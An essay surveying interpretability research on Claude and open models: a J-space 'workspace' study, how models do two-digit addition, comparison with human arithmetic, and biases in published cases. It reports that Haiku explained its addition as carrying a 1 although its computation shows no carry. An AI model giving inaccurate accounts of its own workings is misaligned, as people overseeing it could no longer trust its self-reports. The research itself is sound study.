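Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The *J-space* is the set of activity patterns that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

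### Reporting, holding in mind and reasoning

The researchers chose the J-space only for its link to words, so a connection with what Claude says was expected. They tested whether it also had the other properties of a workspace.

When researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the answer. Swapping its vector for the "Rugby" vector made Sonnet say "Rugby". To test whether the J-space matters more than other activity, they split Sonnet's representation of each concept into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new word into Sonnet's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the much larger outside part.

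The researchers also told Sonnet that someone might have planted a thought in its activity and asked what it noticed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had found that models can sometimes identify a concept planted this way. Sonnet named the planted concept in most trials. When the researchers planted "lightning", Sonnet wrote the word where it was asked to report the thought, but not earlier in its response. So the vector made the concept available to report without forcing Sonnet to say it immediately.

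Sonnet could also keep a concept active while doing another task. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, but the J-lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon". When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" later. A concept appeared more often when the models were told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

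The tests of reasoning add evidence on two-step questions. Asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", Sonnet represented "spider" in its middle layers and answered 8. Swapping that representation for one of "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions like this, the swap changed the answer to match the new intermediate fact 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. This is a much broader test than the swap in the Dallas circuit, which used a single prompt.

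Swaps of the intermediate fact took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that later layers worked out the answer, rather than the swap inserting it directly, which could have happened if the vector for "ant" already contained some information about 6.

The researchers also used the J-lens to find a planned rhyme. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which is backward planning over a short distance. They made the swap at every token, so this doesn't show where Sonnet stores the plan.

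When Sonnet gave the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the English words with "long" and "longer" made Sonnet write the Chinese word for "long". So in this newer model, English may be part of how Claude reaches a Chinese answer, as well as its default output language.

Information in a workspace should be useful for many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the vector for one item with the vector for another, such as France with China, while Claude processed prompts asking for facts like a country's capital, language or continent. The answer for the new item ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, animals, months and numbers, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The result is modest, though some failures may have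 happened because Claude's working representation of a concept doesn't match the vector for any one token.

### Tasks that don't use the J-space

People can use well-practised skills without conscious attention. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in Sonnet. They gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Sonnet answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used information about the language from outside the J-space.

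They then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words that Sonnet was about to write. Sonnet could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions well. The strongest version of this intervention reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Sonnet also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Anthropic's plain-language summary says Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which is a little too strong. Sonnet's results on maths problems held up much better when it could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to keep them in the J-space.

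"Automatic" may not mean the same thing for Claude as for people. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest defining automatic tasks in a model as the ones that don't. Under that definition, finding a task that doesn't need the J-space can't count against the theory. Cases like the Spanish passage, where the same information has different effects depending on the task, are more persuasive evidence.

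### Which parts of a workspace are present

The J-space resembles a workspace in its structure as well as its uses. Its contents are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, then become meaningful, and near the end switch to the next word Claude will write. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a few attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents between tokens. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads in these layers that did this best, Sonnet's rate of reporting a planted thought fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads had no such effect.

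The workspace's capacity is harder to measure. About 25 J-lens vectors are usually active at once, but several may stand for one idea. When Sonnet read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the workspace at any one point in the list, and only one or two in any layer. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, put human working memory at three or four items. Claude can use attention to retrieve information from anywhere earlier in the text, so it has much less need to keep things in mind than a person does.

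Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the study a landmark. In their first draft, they objected that it hadn't demonstrated ignition, and the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet a blend of two country names in place of a single name. Sonnet's activity followed the proportions of the blend in the early layers, but from about the point where the J-space becomes meaningful, it switched sharply to one country or the other. This looks somewhat like ignition, though they say it is unclear whether it matches the sharp competition thought to occur in the brain.

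The two neuroscientists also suggested a test that psychologists use on people. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name the implied country. But when Claude was supposed to name a different one, it answered "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. Claude seems to need the concept in that part of the J-space to hold back an obvious answer.

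Other parts of the theory are missing from the model. Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate processors for a workspace to connect. A standard transformer also has no loops within a single run, whereas the brain's workspace depends on activity that feeds back on itself. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. The lens can only detect concepts with a one-token name, and it can show that "spider" and "legs" are both present but not how they are related.

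*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic, includes a response from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI. They think the evidence is strong that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They find the evidence that these representations form a single connected stream suggestive but inconclusive, and they want more evidence before calling the stream a workspace in the theory's full sense. One of their reasons is that the J-lens looks for vectors with a large effect on later words, so it may find vectors that have wide influence but little else in common.

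The collection includes a response from Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reproduced some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications make it less likely that the J-space is specific to Claude, but the detailed evidence for a workspace still comes from Anthropic's own experiments.

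### Access and experience

The study's claim is about *access consciousness*, meaning that information is available for reasoning, speech and control of behaviour. Philosophers distinguish this from *phenomenal consciousness*, which means that being in a state feels like something. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

The outside experts disagree about how closely access and experience are connected. Dehaene and Naccache think that a full explanation of access would leave nothing further to explain. They still see large differences between Claude and people, including Claude's lack of a body and of lasting memories of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues think the results should modestly raise the probability that models like Claude have experiences, but remain highly uncertain. A workspace might be enough for experience only in a living brain, or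 only when connected to particular senses or emotions.

What Claude writes about itself doesn't settle whether it has experiences. Removing part of the J-space made its descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect when Claude described another person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The result is therefore better evidence about how Claude writes about experience than about whether it has any.

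## Two-digit addition, the standard example of a non-human mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out its last digit in parallel, apparently without carrying a 1. People who think language models work in alien ways often point to addition as an example. The method looks very strange next to the one children learn at school, but most adults don't use the school method in their heads either. A fair comparison would be with adult mental arithmetic, and we should ask the same questions about this circuit as about the other cases.

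### From 36 + 59 to 95

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and computed an attribution graph for its answer, 95. To label the features, they ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. These labels are more reliable than most because the plots cover every such sum, not just a sample of texts.

One path in the graph finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for totals ending in 5. Another path estimates the total. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates features for a total near 92. A third path of medium precision also contributes. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers, where the paths combine.

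A last digit of 5 leaves 5, 15, 25 and so on as possible answers, so the estimate has to be narrow enough to rule out all but one. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any run of ten consecutive whole numbers contains exactly one. A range of 88 to 97 leaves only 95, but a range of 80 to 98 leaves both 85 and 95.

The tens digits alone give that wider range, since a number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98. To choose between 85 and 95, a schoolchild checks whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and carries a 1 if they do. Haiku instead gets this information from a finer estimate. For example, if one number is exactly 36 and the other is between 55 and 64, the total is between 91 and 100, so only 95 fits.

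The feature for 6 and 9 is like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues call it a *lookup table* feature. They also explain why the model needs this step. Before the threshold that switches it on, a feature's input $f(x, y)$ is just a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a feature computes a score by adding one contribution from each number, and responds when the score is positive. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which make 5, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't, because the scores for each pair of sums add up to the same amount. So no such feature can recognise "makes 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, which later features can put together.

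### Changing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as would be expected if it had used the 9 twice, since 9 and 9 make 18. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 expected from using the 6 twice. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

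Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect, weakening the estimate but not the last-digit path. Suppressing the lookup table feature spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers. These results are good evidence that Haiku uses both paths and that they are largely separate.

The label "near 92" is only approximate, since an estimate of exactly 92 would have favoured 88 over 98, because 88 is closer. Some features in the graphs respond to totals that start with 9, and these may have kept the answer in the nineties.

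The same team found that the lookup table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't mention addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. Like the swap from Texas to California, this is a more specific test than suppression. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval of about 39 minutes started at minute 6. The last-digit path therefore generalises well beyond written sums, although it isn't clear how Haiku recognises what to add in each case.

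Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it answered 27. Features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely answer, but other features, which seem to detect that the calculation isn't finished, led Haiku to multiply the 9 by 3 instead. Haiku used the 9 without stating it, as it did with Texas in the Dallas question.

### Haiku's explanation of its method

The researchers also asked Haiku for the sum in ordinary words and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers computed a new attribution graph for the answer, 95, and found the same features as before, so the conversational wording hadn't made Haiku switch to the school method.

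*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* attributes the mismatch to how Haiku learned the two skills. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, many of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever computation produced the right numbers. Neither process required the explanation to match the computation.

The mismatch is a good reason not to trust Haiku's account of its arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that the arithmetic itself is non-human, because people can also add one way and describe another.

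### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent single numbers. They studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got between 77% and 98% of the same 10,000 sums right. In these models, part of the activity for a number rises steadily with its size, and part repeats in cycles. They modelled the activity for a number $a$ as

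$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

where the cycles $T$ have lengths 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. With one cycle, the numbers form a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. The height of a step gives the size of the number, and for a cycle of 10, its position around the staircase gives the last digit.

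On a circle with ten positions, one for each last digit, neighboring positions are 36 degrees apart. The number 36 is therefore at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position for 5, the last digit of 95. The circle doesn't record the full turn, so the carry is lost. The longer cycle and the straight part of the helix have to supply the rest of the sum.

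Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the *Clock* algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix by activation patching. The experiment changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activity at that number with the helix's values for the original number. In the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the original activity was restored in full. A standard compression of the activity to nine dimensions, the same number as the helix, raised the score by 6.13, and a polynomial curve raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random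 order didn't have this effect. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity for the number.

So these models use the helix to add, but the evidence for rotation is less complete. The researchers suspect that the models combine the two numbers with an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they couldn't find the step where this happens. The helix for the total also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, so Llama3.1-8B may partly use another method.

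### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argued that models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, much like the one in Othello-GPT, rather than a single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. One of these responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score for 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most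 important neurons to at least one rule like these.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many of the covered problems right, partly because several rules support each answer. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

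They chose the types of rule by looking at plots of the neurons, and acknowledge that people may impose their own categories this way. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule covers, so many matches are loose.

The helix and the heuristics are probably two descriptions of much the same process. A neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 implements a narrow rule and also detects one position on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that fit both accounts. Neither account covers everything. Features for totals that start with 9, for example, don't correspond to any cycle. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified explanation of how models do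 arithmetic an open problem.

### Carrying by degrees

In all these experiments, the model could write its answer as a single token. A model that writes a long total one digit at a time, from the left, has to account for carries from the digits to the right before it has written those digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B by having it add three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. For the digit at position $p$, this quantity is

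$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^{\,j}}$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds digit, $\Phi$ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

If the model's estimate of $\Phi$ is slightly noisy, it should make most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. For example, it could estimate a true value of 0.98 as 1.01 and write a digit that is too high by one. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B's errors. They also found that activity in the model's last layer changed smoothly with $\Phi$, and that a probe on that layer could often read the correct digit even when the model was about to write the wrong one.

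A person adding columns from the right would have no special trouble with 0.98, because each column either produces a carry or doesn't. Even someone working from the left would probably look at the next column and decide whether to carry, rather than sense how close it was to carrying. This may be the least humanlike thing researchers have found about addition in language models.

### How people add in their heads

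Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, recorded how students added two-digit numbers such as 59 and 63. The students used *columnar retrieval*, adding each column from memorised sums, on 56% of the problems. On many of the others, they rounded one or both numbers. Students with high maths anxiety pictured the problem written vertically 16% of the time, compared with 6% for those with low maths anxiety.

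Students used columnar retrieval less often when a problem required a carry. Its use fell from 74% of the time in both groups to 50% in the low-anxiety group and 27% in the high-anxiety group. A carry also added about 1.8 seconds to the average answer time in the low-anxiety group and 3.9 seconds in the high-anxiety group.

Children use several methods too. *Improving mental arithmetic ability of primary school students with schema teaching method* describes one in which a child splits only the second number, so that 36 + 59 becomes 36 + 50 = 86 and then 86 + 9 = 95. Another is to add the tens and the ones separately, as Carla does. A child can also imagine doing the sum on paper, but researchers consider this inefficient.

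Haiku's lookup table for single digits is its closest match to human arithmetic, and the Anthropic researchers note that many people have memorised the same table. But psychologists disagree about how adults add the very smallest numbers. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (2020), Thevenot and Barrouillet argue that adults add numbers from 1 to 4 by counting so quickly that they don't notice it. When adults added 1 to a number, they took 28 milliseconds longer for each increase in that number up to 4, but only 7 milliseconds longer for each increase among somewhat larger numbers. Other psychologists think that adults simply remember these answers, but the dispute doesn't extend to larger sums such as 6 + 9.

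*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* points out that people's self-reports can't distinguish remembering an answer from running an automatic procedure. In *Give or Take*, people reported retrieving the answer for 63% of additions, but some of them may have been counting without knowing it. Anthropic similarly notes that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

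Haiku's mistake about its method still seems larger than these. It described a sequence of steps, including a carry, that its attribution graph doesn't contain. A person who reports carrying a 1 has usually done so consciously, and the extra seconds people take on carry problems suggest that something like carrying does happen.

People also have versions of the other parts of Haiku's method. They can estimate a total by rounding, as participants did in *Age-Related Differences of Individuals’ Arithmetic Strategy Utilization* when researchers told them to estimate 32 + 56 as 30 + 50 or 40 + 60. They can also use the last digit to check an answer. According to *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems*, people usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. A person can tell from the last digit that 23 is odd, while the right answer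 is even.

Rounding gives people an approximate answer, and checking whether the total should be odd or even helps them reject a wrong one. These experiments don't show people combining an estimate with a last digit to produce an exact total, which is how Haiku adds.

### What is alien about it

Several parts of Haiku's method seem alien only when compared with written addition. Haiku computes the last digit separately from the size of the sum, uses a stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and doesn't carry. People also add without carrying, as Ben did when he added 48 and 27 by rounding 48 up to 50.

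The cycles of the helix also have a familiar parallel in decimal notation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark point out is itself a helix of this kind. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and the last two digits repeat every hundred. People's addition depends on base ten too. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that adults add a list of numbers more easily if it contains pairs that make a round total, and that they reorder the numbers to use these pairs.

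The differences are clearer in the intermediate results and the steps. A person who adds 6 and 9 gets 15 and has to add the 1 to the tens, but Haiku's last-digit path produces only the 5. Haiku also seems to have learned the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60" as if it were a fact in a table, and people don't memorise approximate sums. It runs its paths in parallel, whereas people describe working in steps that each use the previous result. If a humanlike mechanism has to use the same algorithm as people, Haiku's addition qualifies only at the coarsest level of description.

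Comparing errors could show whether people who have to answer very quickly use a method closer to Haiku's. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 answers 85, which is ten too low. An estimate that is too low would also give 85, but one that is too high would give 105, which forgetting to carry can't explain. If people in a hurry were often exactly ten too high as well as ten too low, they would probably be relying on an estimate too.

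## Whether the published cases are a fair sample

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku includes both the addition circuit, which taken alone may suggest that the model works in alien ways, and the carrot couplet, which may suggest that it works much as people do. Neither example shows how common its kind of mechanism is. To judge that, we need to know how the researchers chose their examples and which mechanisms their methods tend to miss.

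### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to measure precisely. The published cases are all successes. Even for these, they think they described only a small fraction of what Haiku was doing. They mostly left out "boring" features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about numbers.

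The researchers also chose which prompts to try, so the figure doesn't apply to everything people ask Haiku. They tried to settle on each case before running follow-up experiments on it. This guards against choosing cases because the experiments worked, but it doesn't make the cases typical.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the cases existence proofs and a biased sample. But they also write that Haiku "routinely" takes several reasoning steps internally, which is a claim about frequency. They may have based it on graphs they didn't publish, but the published cases can't support it.

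How much the bias matters depends on whether humanlike mechanisms are easier to make out in a graph than other mechanisms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Haiku uses a humanlike mechanism for 30 out of 100 prompts. Suppose also that researchers find the graph *legible*, meaning they can make sense of it, for half of those 30 prompts and for one in seven of the other 70.

| Mechanism | Prompts | Legible | Share of legible prompts |
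|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 30 | 15 | 60% |
| Other | 70 | 10 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 25 | 100% |

These researchers would get insight from a quarter of their prompts, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Most of the mechanisms they understood would look humanlike, although most of Haiku's mechanisms were not. In general, if $h$ is the true share of humanlike mechanisms, and researchers find a fraction $p$ of these and a fraction $q$ of the others legible, the share that looks humanlike is

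$$s = \frac{hp}{hp + (1-h)q}$$

This equals $h$ only if $p$ and $q$ are the same, or if all or none of the mechanisms are humanlike. The bias could also go the other way. If 70% of mechanisms were humanlike but legible one time in seven, and the rest were legible half the time, a quarter of the prompts would again be legible, but only 40% of those would look humanlike.

Without knowing $p$ and $q$, we could learn little from even a careful count of the legible cases. In the first example, the researchers know that 15 prompts involve a humanlike mechanism and 10 don't, but they know nothing about the other 75, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 90%.

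Nobody can measure $p$ and $q$ directly, because that would require knowing which mechanisms underlie the graphs that nobody can interpret. But we can examine which kind of mechanism each part of the method favours.

### Names and groups

Researchers can easily label a feature that responds to mentions of Texas, but not one that responds to a mixture of contexts that people have no word for. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent humanlike content, since researchers can more easily name features that match concepts they already have.

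Labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues plotted their addition features against all 10,000 sums, they found many mistakes in labels they had based on sample texts. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as one for totals ending in 5. With that label, the graph would have seemed to skip a step, because a feature for the inputs would have looked like one for the result. They expect labelling to be much harder in areas less clear-cut than arithmetic, such as refusing a request, which involves many slightly different features.

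Arithmetic may be the best-known non-human mechanism partly because of these plots. A feature for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" matches no everyday concept, and someone reading only sample texts might well have given it a vaguer label or none. Ordinary language has no complete set of inputs to plot, so equally strange features could be common there without anyone recognising them.

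After labelling the features, the researchers group similar ones by hand because the features are often narrower than the concepts people use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. One of the features in the "Texas" group for the Dallas question mainly responds to text about law and government in Texas.

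Grouping these features is reasonable, because only their connection with Texas matters for that question. But the resulting diagram has a few boxes named after familiar ideas, so it looks much more like a person's train of thought than the pruned graph does, with its hundreds of separate features. The resemblance isn't necessarily false, since a person's idea of Texas presumably has many parts too, but the diagram makes it look simpler than it is.

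Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work. An automatic method could still group features badly, but it would treat every graph the same way, regardless of what the researchers hoped to find.

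The cross-layer transcoder also makes the steps look neater. For the Copenhagen analogy, graphs built from ordinary one-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, then city and country features repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this back-and-forth. If Haiku's own computation has it, the cross-layer transcoder is responsible for part of the neat progression from one fact to the next.

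### What the graphs leave out

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the computation behind an attribution graph reproduces the model's output on its prompt exactly because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture. The match would be exact however little the researchers understood, so it isn't strong evidence that the graph is right.

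In some graphs, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its usual input. Successful cases are therefore more likely to involve ordinary sentences, and a model may well use stranger methods on unusual text.

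Because the graphs don't explain attention, they could leave out humanlike mechanisms as well as non-human ones. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" was earlier in the text. In much simpler models, researchers have found *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. A person would probably remember who the aunt was, without searching for the last time the word "aunt" came up, so if Haiku uses induction heads here, the graph has left out a non-human step. Ameisen and colleagues chose cases in which attention wasn't central, and report many others in which it made their graphs essentially useless.

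The graphs also show only active features, although it can matter that a feature is inactive. When someone asks Haiku a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. A graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan doesn't show this, because the "can't answer" features are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found the mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin". They describe it as a possible basis for a simple awareness of what the model knows, so leaving out inactive features can hide mechanisms that look humanlike.

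Naming and grouping features therefore probably exaggerates the resemblance to people, while the effect of the other gaps is harder to predict. The interventions on the Texas and "rabbit" features worked, so nothing here is a reason to doubt that those features are real. But the three-quarters of prompts without a clear explanation may not resemble the quarter with one.

### Choosing words and examples

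The words researchers use also affect how humanlike a mechanism seems. Lindsey and colleagues write that Haiku reasons "in its head". They explain in a note that they mean it doesn't write the steps down, but the phrase suggests more than that. In another case, Haiku worked backwards from a target answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. They say that Haiku "confabulates" this value. In psychology, to confabulate is to invent a memory or explanation without realising it. The graph can show that the answer influenced the working, but not that the rest of the term's psychological meaning applies.

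"Planning" is easier to defend, because Lindsey and colleagues say what would count as planning, and the results of their interventions on the carrot couplet fit that description. But the word also suggests deliberate effort, and the experiments provide no evidence of that.

Wording can also make a mechanism seem less humanlike. "Bag of heuristics" suggests unrelated tricks. In Haiku's addition circuit, Ameisen and colleagues found that simple rules about the two numbers feed into more complex rules about the total, so they prefer "graph of heuristics".

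Surprising results are also more likely to be written up and repeated. The poem surprised the researchers because they expected Haiku to improvise, and the addition circuit surprises readers because they expect something like the school method. This selection therefore doesn't consistently favour humanlike or alien mechanisms, but it probably favours clear examples of either over mixed ones, such as the Dallas question, where Haiku uses both a two-step route and a shortcut.

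Lindsey and colleagues didn't present the addition circuit as an alien mechanism, though it has become the standard example of one. In their summary, they use the poem as their example of forming a plan and working backwards from a goal, and addition mainly to show that Haiku runs separate processes in parallel and reuses the same features in very different contexts. They describe Haiku's addition strategy as only "a bit different" from the standard human methods.

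They do end by saying that AI resembles human intelligence in some respects and is "entirely alien" in others. But they don't say which of their cases show the similarities and which show the differences, so a reader can find support for either view.

A short summary has room for only one or two cases. When Anthropic published the two papers in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison linked to them on his blog and picked out the circuits that Haiku shares between languages, rather than the poem or addition. He wrote that these circuits hint at an intriguing level of generalisation. Readers who started from the shared circuits, the poem or addition would each have formed a rather different impression of the research.

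### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions. The scan covered so many small regions that activity in some of them matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

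*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its authors gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so it couldn't have learned anything about film reviews. When they fed it 300 film reviews, parts of its activity still appeared to track whether a review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

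A standard statistical correction removes the chance matches. A result is harder to judge when it is well above chance but a random network would produce one nearly as large. This can happen because a random network still preserves some information about its input, which a probe can pick up. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on versions of the network with random weights. For probes, this eliminated some findings and substantially reduced the size of others. Twenty random versions are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the control needn't take much compute.

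The same problem affects features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained *sparse autoencoders* on ordinary Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. Sparse autoencoders are closely related to transcoders and reconstruct a model's activity from sparse features. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the ordinary models on automatic tests of interpretability.

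A feature that responds to one particular word may be easy to label even in a random network, because the network still receives different input for different words. Heap and colleagues' result is therefore a bigger problem for a feature that responds to the word "rabbit" than for one that represents Texas when the prompt mentions only Dallas. They recommend measuring how abstract features are, as well as comparing them with features from random networks. They didn't test attribution graphs, and their result doesn't undermine the evidence from an intervention that changes an answer in a specific, predicted way.

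Jacopin applied both kinds of control to steering in small open models. As in Haiku, injecting a rhyme feature had a strong effect at only one token, but that token was usually the last one before the rhyme and never the newline. To test whether this pattern was meaningful, Jacopin replaced the rhyme feature with randomly chosen features. Each random feature also tends to promote some word, and the table shows the highest probability that any of ten random features gave to its word.

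| Model | Rhyme feature | Best random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.0000036 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.85 | 0.0029 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.009 | 0.0023 |

Most random features also had their effect at the last token, including all ten in Gemma. An effect at a single token is weak evidence by itself, because it may only show where any injected feature has the most influence on the next word. The size of the effect is much better evidence in Gemma and Llama. In Qwen, the rhyme feature was only four times as effective as the best random one, so Jacopin doesn't count that result as a success.

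Jacopin also ran the experiment on Gemma with random weights. The injected word became at most 99 times more likely, compared with nearly ten million times in the trained model, so the effect depends on what Gemma learned. These controls don't explain away the Haiku result, because Haiku's effect was at the newline, where the small models' features had almost no effect. Injecting random features at Haiku's newline would still be a useful check.

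### Testing the graphs on other prompts

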